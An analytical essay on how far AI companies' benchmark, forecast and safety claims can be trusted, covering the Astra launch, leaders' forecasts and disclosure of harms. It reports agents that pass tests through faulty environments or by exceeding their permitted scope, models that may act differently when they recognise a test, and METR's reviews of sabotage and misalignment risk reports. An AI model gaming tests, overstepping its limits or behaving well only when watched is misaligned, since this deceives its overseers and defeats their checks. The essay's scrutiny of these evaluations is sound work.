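OpenAI's launch of Astra showed how unreliable such figures can be. The company published its post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the numbers had changed in between, and that some changed again by the next day.

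| Figure in the post | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, about 5:20 p.m. | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of made-up facts | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of made-up facts | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

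FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking. Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 just as the post became widely available, then fell to 14.6.

OpenAI said that most tests have a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. The evidence fits haste better than a plan to deceive. Several changes made Astra look worse by comparison, since the post also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark by nearly two points each and doubled Sol's hacking score. OpenAI had also reversed the most flattering change within about a day. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late shifts are common because the setup is still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to say what they had changed.

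But a figure that can halve and double again within a day is too unstable for fine comparisons. Anka Reuel, who led the *Evaluation Cards* work, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in the test for made-up facts. The launch post also said its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so they describe the most expensive setting, while many customers will use a cheaper one.

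### Questions the model has seen before

Repeating a benchmark can't reveal every kind of inflation. If the questions were in the model's training data, the model can recall the answers, and an outsider will get the same high score as the company did. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, but has memorised a tenth of the test's answers. It will score about 64%.

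Researchers can detect memorised answers by testing a model on problems written after its training ended. *Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, reports that models from DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did sharply worse on programming puzzles newer than their training data. Those models are old now, and the new puzzles might also have been harder, but memorising would produce such a drop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that scores can reflect memorised answers. Epoch AI's and Donahue's comparisons could not have caught this, so their reassuring results apply to how companies report scores and leave open how well those scores measure ability.

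Agents have more ways to earn undeserved points. Epoch AI notes that an agent with web access may find the test's dataset or a site that reposts part of a problem, and that faults in the test environment sometimes let agents pass without doing the task. OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. A model that does this could gain points on other benchmarks by breaking their rules, and the published score wouldn't show how many.

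The tasks may also be faulty. LayerLens, which sells testing software, reports in *What a benchmark score actually measures* that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after human reviewers judged 249 of the 730 tasks broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, which makes models look worse, while others pass an empty answer, which makes them look better.

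### From a score to useful work

Companies exaggerate most when they use a score to make claims about work. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model probably marked the beginning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the company's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words quoted in the headline.

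The post's own figures are more modest. It calls Astra "the world's best computer use model" and suggests using it for online forms, customer records and calendars. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests such work, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. This is a solid improvement, but if the score is roughly the share of tasks done properly, Astra got more than one in four wrong. Someone who gives it their tax form would need to check the result, which may take a good part of the time the model saved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmarks also often fail to predict performance in real use, partly because they run automatically in controlled conditions.

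Two months later OpenAI published figures that are a better guide. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

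A company that wanted only to impress would have left out the 25% figure. Reporting the failures also helps the company present its progress as rapid, though, and part of the increase may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. Still, it is hard to see an agent that fails at more than half of such tasks as a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, even allowing that AI research is harder than most jobs.

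### When the claims hold up, or fall short of the truth

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The withdrawals, which made headlines, affected 0.4% of the manuscripts. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof. Readers of those papers have to check that the code states the right theorem, but they can then trust the proof regardless of who wrote it or what the writer stood to gain.

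Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in 11. Omitting the unsuccessful attempts would badly mislead readers who want to know how reliable the model is, but not those who want to know whether AI can solve open problems at all, because one correct proof is enough to show that it can.

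The manuscripts came from a model that outsiders could not buy, like the one Anthropic was keeping for its own staff in August. Anyone who judges the state of AI by the products on sale, and then lowers that estimate to allow for salesmanship, may underestimate it.

Companies sometimes correct outsiders downwards as well. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic seems to have had something to lose by saying this, since investors tend to take huge training runs as a sign of strength. It also had something to gain, since the lower figure makes the company seem efficient and a 2025 California law on the most advanced models applies only above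 10^26 operations. Whatever the motive, outsiders had overestimated training compute, an input to these models, without the company exaggerating it.

### Which claims to discount

Computer-checked proofs, working programs and other results that anyone can inspect need almost no discount. A score on a fixed, well-known benchmark needs very little if an outsider has reproduced it with the same harness. If nobody has, taking off a few points is reasonable. Donahue's five-point discount is probably high for question-and-answer tests, but it may be too low for agent benchmarks. The harness matters most there, and in the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, the developer was unusually often the only source of scores.

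A company's claim that its model beats its competitors' models deserves more suspicion than the scores behind it. If the company reports a lead of two or three points, that is almost no evidence that its model is better, because noise, the harness or the choice of test could each produce a gap that size. On agent tasks, even a ten-point lead is doubtful unless one tester ran both models in the same way. Improvement from one of a company's models to the next is easier to trust, because a company that inflates its scores by a few points would inflate the old and new scores about equally. This doesn't hold for old benchmarks whose questions have had years to leak into training data.

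The statements that deserve the most skepticism are those about usefulness, such as a customer's estimate of months saved, a slogan about professional work, or a claim about the arrival of AGI. The company picks the example and defines success, and nobody repeats the measurement. It makes sense to look for a failure rate on work like one's own and, if the company doesn't give one, to read the claim as showing only that the result has happened at least once.

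## How accurate have AI company leaders' forecasts been?

Several forecasts that AI company leaders made in 2024 and 2025 have now reached their deadlines, so outsiders can check them.

It would be easy to collect a dozen failed forecasts or a dozen successful ones, so the choice of forecasts matters as much as the grading. Six of the seven below come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly list by the researcher Jessica Taylor. They include every forecast on the list that was due by the end of 2026 and came from a company that trains leading models, or from someone who leads such a company or its AI work. The seventh, by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, is included because a panel of outside experts answered almost the same question that year. Taylor and the panel's organisers picked at least five of the seven before anyone knew the outcome. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term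 forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Not met | 11 months so far |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Not met | 26 days left |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Not met, unless he meant only some companies | Up to 15 months so far |
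| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Not met if taken literally | 26 days left |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | His company solves a famous mathematics problem | July 2026 | OpenAI solved it in September | 2 months, and by a rival |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for some of Meta's projects | Late 2026 | Probably met | None |
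| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met and exceeded | None |

### The misses

Musk has the worst record. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". According to Gizmodo (2025), he was asked a month later how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and answered "Next year", and by the end of 2025 he was saying it could come as soon as 2026. The hobbyist tracker AGIRecord also lists him as saying in 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years.

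AI now beats the best humans at some things, including parts of mathematics, but it is still far from being smarter than every human at everything. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Amodei's forecast about code was wrong, but better than its reputation. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and said it "may" write essentially all code within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption left out the "may".

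Amodei did not say whose code he meant. AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026, and the forecast may have come true fairly soon in some teams. If he meant all the world's code, the forecast was surely false in September 2025 and probably still is. Taylor graded it "False in the relevant sense", rejecting the number of lines as a measure.

Suleyman's forecast is the hardest to grade, because an agent can already run for as long as somebody pays for it, whether or not it completes its task. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In May 2026 the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Models have improved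 since then, but no model's limit is close to infinite.

### The hits

OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The more significant ones came about two years early. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named as the most important in mathematics. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Euronews, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and found every step valid.

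So the company's forecast was too low, even though it had every reason to promise a lot. "Very small discoveries" was also an easy target, and leaders who want a good record can always make modest forecasts.

Zuckerberg's forecast was about projects inside Meta, which outsiders can't inspect. It probably came true, since AI now writes most code at the leading companies.

Hassabis said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need "a year or year and a half". Someone else solved it, but his timing was off by only about two months.

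### Wrong about when, or wrong about what

A forecast can be wrong about timing, when something happens later than predicted, or about direction, when progress stalls, reverses or goes somewhere else. All the clear misses in the table look like errors of timing so far, because AI has moved a long way towards what Musk, Amodei and Suleyman described. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but doubted he would have predicted the particular direction coding took.

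Calling a missed forecast a timing error is a limited excuse, because a forecaster can keep using it however far the date slips. The table's delays for unmet forecasts are also only minimums. Musk's forecast is 11 months late so far and could end up years late, so averaging the delays could make the leaders look more accurate than they turn out to be.

Seven forecasts are also very few. Two came true outright, which would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 71% if the forecasts were independent. They are not, since most depend on how fast the same kind of model improves. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, marking 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The leaders' record is too short to show whether they do worse than that.

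### Forecasters with no model to sell

People without a stake in AI companies have made large errors too, mostly in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of these were about AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

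| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

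A single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of these four failures. Neutral forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. The same participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. In both fields the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Experts may tend to expect more progress in their own subject, in which case company leaders could be an extreme example of a general habit that happened to make forecasts more accurate in AI.

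Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The second rule resembles Amodei's method. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he starts from "the exponential", the steady gains from training models on more data with more computing power, and that he was 70% or 80% confident it would produce AI as able as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years. Part of the leaders' advantage may be that they expected the trend to continue when others did not. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and people's estimates of long-term risk, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that someone is a better judge of catastrophic risk.

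Outsiders were still too cautious about mathematics three years later. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the several hundred experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whom it surveys regularly, when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI did so about a year after the survey. A strict reading of the question could still delay its official resolution, because a prize requires at least two years of scrutiny.

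In their written reasons, experts who gave high odds often cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those who gave low odds mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. In this case, discounting Hassabis heavily because he had something to sell made people's forecasts worse.

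The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% on the first three tiers by 2030. By September 2026, Astra had almost full marks on the harder fourth tier. But outsiders sometimes overestimate progress. On at least one benchmark, forecasters predicted a higher score for 2025 than any model achieved, though Epoch AI thought this was probably no reason for them to change their views much.

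### How an outside review ranks the groups

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters. It describes company leaders as "Most right recently" but historically too optimistic, and lists selection bias and "Incentives to hype" among their weaknesses. It predicts that progress will be slower than the leaders say, "but maybe only by a few years".

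Other groups' forecasts also have problems. In 2022, published AI researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, which was at least three years too late. Their 2023 answers also contradicted each other. They gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2079, although occupations consist of tasks. The superforecasters of 2022 knew less about AI and gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030, but people who choose to study AI closely probably already think it matters.

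80,000 Hours' good rating of the leaders covers years in which AI improved unusually fast, and someone who always forecasts rapid progress will look accurate in such years. The leaders' rating would fall if progress slowed.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

| Who and when | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
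| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, February 2026 | AI that passes four tests, including robotics | 50% chance by 2033 |
| Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2047 |
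| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its rapid-progress scenario "AI 2027", moved its dates sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Before that, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group sells no models, but it has a reputation for bold forecasts to protect. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast probably depends partly on what companies disclose. Hassabis has also moved his date closer, telling interviewers that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal. Legg called his 65% estimate provisional, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

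The panel's forecasts put AGI later than they appear to, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so a 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption is roughly a 40% chance overall. The forecast year also depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be after it does. The survey ended before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Its experts had also expected the best METR score at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the Mythos preview almost reached that while the survey was still open.

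Outsiders can also keep pushing a date back without noticing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers habitually place AGI 15 to 25 years away. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put it 24 years away, and so did the panel in 2026. The two surveys had different participants and definitions, but the unchanged 24-year gap looks a little like Musk's repeated forecasts of "next year."

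### Do people in the industry forecast differently?

Murphy and colleagues found that the forecasts of the panel's industry members, economists and policy researchers differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. All three groups expected much slower progress than company leaders did. This counts against the idea that working in AI is enough to make someone's forecasts optimistic, but it is weak evidence about the companies themselves, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. The panel members also answered a survey, while leaders speak to investors and the press. The gap between leaders and everyone else could come from what leaders know, what they want others to believe, or what sort of person founds an AI company, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

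Leaders also disagree. In 2025 Musk expected superintelligence by the end of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before January 2029, and Hassabis expected it in three to five years. Gizmodo reported that Suleyman called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". A shared interest could make every date too early, but it can't explain why the dates differ by years. Different interests might explain some of the gap, since Google can fund its research from advertising while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have had to persuade investors. But Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, and they work for the same company.

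Much of the disagreement may be about how to define AGI. OpenAI said in September that Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI, which would mean Altman's forecast came true more than two years early. The institute's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Astra falls well short of that. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics, but also too loose because a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

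A clear test would make leaders' forecasts easier to judge than another date would. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A leader who predicted the year a system would pass this test could not later claim to have meant something else.

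## Do AI companies understate the danger of their models?

A company can make a model look safer than it is without writing anything false. It can skip a test, run it badly, or draw a firmer conclusion than the results support. Outsiders have no register of tests like the FDA's to check this against, but they can compare what a company reports with what others report, and the company's conclusions with its own results.

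### Harms happening now

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Anka Reuel's team searched 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

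Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies because the team found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in full. But the developers' score is low even without the comparison, since an average of 0.77 means that at least 61% of the scores were 0 or 1.

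Some of the companies scored much better than others.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.32 |

Anthropic warns about catastrophe more than Google, Meta or OpenAI do, but it reported less than they did about these everyday harms, so frankness about one kind of danger is evidently a poor guide to frankness about another.

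Reporting has also become less detailed. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental cost, and those released three years later averaged 0.18. The team saw declines within single companies too, so the fall isn't only due to newer, less open companies joining the sample. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for the latest ones. The trend for bias reporting is less certain. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. The 2022 figure also covers only four models.

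The team interviewed ten people who worked for developers, and some were blunt about the reasons. One at a for-profit company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content, which embarrasses a company when it appears in screenshots, got the most consistent attention. These accounts are consistent with companies testing mainly for the harms that customers notice.

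Interviewees also gave the more innocent explanation that good methods don't exist. Bias depends on context, and one person described designing new tests as "incredibly time consuming". This seems a fair excuse for privacy and labour conditions, which hardly anyone has worked out how to score, but it is a poor one for environmental impact, which the same industry used to report. Some data-centre operators won't say where their buildings are, which makes emissions hard to calculate, but a developer could still publish what hardware it used and for how long. Only the developer has these figures, so outsiders can't fill the gap.

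Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. Some of the researchers had also worked on models in the sample, though the team scored those models the same way as the others. The scores measure how much companies disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean the harm is large.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies can choose what goes into a system card, but listed companies' annual reports must follow US rules on disclosing risk factors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then closely read the relevant sentences from 50 companies. The most common topics were legal risk and competition, with about 11 and eight sentences per report, compared with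 five on risks to society. No company in the sample mentioned job losses from AI, its environmental harm, or dangerous capabilities. The ten largest technology firms, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, tended to blame risks to society on other people's misuse and seldom discussed their own part in building the systems.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using a list of 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company named that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies had at some point named the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but in 2% of incidents involving disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power.

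A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. Allmendinger and colleagues estimated how often by shuffling the types of risk 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. Companies had named 1% of these social harms in advance, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

The omissions are probably legal. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, and harm to the public rarely costs the company anything. Filings have also improved. The share of incidents whose risk the filings didn't name fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the matching is generous, since even a general sentence about inaccurate AI counts as naming the risk. Companies reported only 1.7% of the incidents, and when they had named a risk beforehand, they usually left the wording unchanged afterwards or revised it only in general terms.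 Language models did most of the sorting, though their results closely matched a human's on a sample.

Listed companies say even less about the worst dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the top 100 mentioned the danger that developers racing one another will neglect safety, which a panel of 272 experts had rated among the most severe. Across all 24 risks, companies were no more likely to mention the ones the experts considered more severe.

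The experts may be wrong about which risks are worst. Saeri and Allmendinger could not include OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which talk about catastrophe far more than most companies, because neither had listed shares when the data were collected. Acknowledging a risk also requires little commitment. The 11 companies acknowledged discrimination over roughly the same years that developers were publishing less detail about bias tests.

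### One company, two standards of proof

Readers who look for a harm can see when a company has said nothing about it. It is harder to notice when a company has tested for a danger but set an unusually high bar for finding it. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) showed how OpenAI set such a bar for a danger result while using a flattering method for a capability score.

OpenAI reported the capability score at the launch of GPT-4o. It comes from MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects. Models usually do better on it when they can work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with this help, and OpenAI compared that with the scores of other models that hadn't had it. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic's best model at the time scored 86.8%, so the unequal comparison turned a lead of 0.4 points into one of 1.9. OpenAI's caption disclosed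 that GPT-4o had this help but obscured the fact that the other models didn't.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help students and experts with a harmful biological task, which it divided into five parts. With GPT-4, the students did better on three parts and the experts on all five, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect.

By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Five unrelated tests at that threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). OpenAI made the usual correction, which is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Each test then has to pass at 1%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%.

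Chan objected that these were five parts of one question, whether the model helped with the whole task, and that the test should add up the parts and apply the 5% threshold once. Tested this way, the improvement was statistically significant for people who already had some expertise.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose people with the model score 1.2 standard errors higher on each of the five parts. Chance produces a gap that big about 23% of the time, so no single part comes close to the 1% threshold. But if the parts are independent, the total gain is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. In practice, a person who is good at one part is probably good at the others too, which makes the total less certain. With a mild correlation of 0.2 between the parts, the total gain is 2.0 standard errors, which is still just significant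 at the 5% level.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% threshold, its chance at the 1% threshold is about 59%, so the risk of missing the effect roughly doubles, from 20% to 41%. A strict threshold is a cautious choice when a company claims that its model can do something useful, but not when it tests for a danger, because then the worse mistake is to miss a real effect.

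OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since the correction is standard and a careful statistician might apply it out of habit. Chan warned that misleading claims aren't always deliberate. A statistically significant effect can also be small, and GPT-4's help may not have mattered much in practice. Even if OpenAI had made both choices at random, both would have favoured it a quarter of the time, so this case alone isn't enough to tell how common the practice is.

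### Results without a threshold

A year later there were more tests, but readers often couldn't tell which results would count as bad. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed the danger tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below its high-risk threshold, but didn't explain what score would have exceeded it. Google DeepMind reported its biology results without any human comparison. For one set of three hacking tests, Anthropic wrote only that its new model did "generally" better than the last one, which had already passed two of them.

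Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies weren't trying hard enough to bring out what their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from the version before it. METR, the independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from that older version. Meta had ruled out dangerous hacking skills in one of its models, but when other researchers repeated its tests with more care, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving it several attempts.

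The last change can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight (1 − 0.85⁸). The right figure depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who can easily try again, or can tell a good answer from a bad one, will have a success rate closer to 73%.

These examples point the opposite way from the evidence on capability. When Donahue compared scores on ordinary benchmarks, the developers' averaged five points higher than outsiders', but on these danger tests outsiders got much better performance from the models than the developers did. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because Stein-Perlman admitted that he "cherry-picked" the examples, since companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic also said that its RE-Bench scores and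 METR's were not directly comparable. And a poor test doesn't mean that the model was dangerous. Meta's model turned out not to be, even after better tests.

### Low risk, weakly argued

By 2026 companies could no longer rely on the argument that their models were too weak to do harm. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was writing long reports arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe despite their capabilities. METR has reviewed several of these reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) covers the first, in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the next, published in February 2026, and found that its section on AI doing AI research didn't adequately support the conclusion.

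In August Anthropic published a third risk report, 186 pages long. Three METR researchers reviewed its section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

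The reason a risk is low matters as much as the estimate. Good safeguards might keep working for the next model, but protection that comes from a model's limited abilities disappears as models improve, and they were improving fast in 2026.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain the complaint. Anthropic claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment which it had failed to notice was "very unlikely". It gave four supporting reasons, and its headings describe the problem as unlikely for two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" for the other two. Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the odds start at even and each reason divides them by three, four independent reasons leave a chance of about 1%. But if all four could fail together, the chance might be as high as 25%. Several could fail together if a model behaves well whenever it recognises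 a test, and Anthropic conceded in the same section that its models might do this more often than it believed.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but removed nothing from it, and METR didn't change any conclusion. The internal version included examples, left out of the public one, that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

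METR later reviewed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a company sets such a threshold so that people will act while the risk is still low, but the second is more worrying.

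Anthropic has also misjudged its own protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that the company disclosed a gap in one of its chemical and biological filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it revised its earlier assessment of that risk. Its earlier assurances were too optimistic, though it presumably believed them.

### Promises to stop

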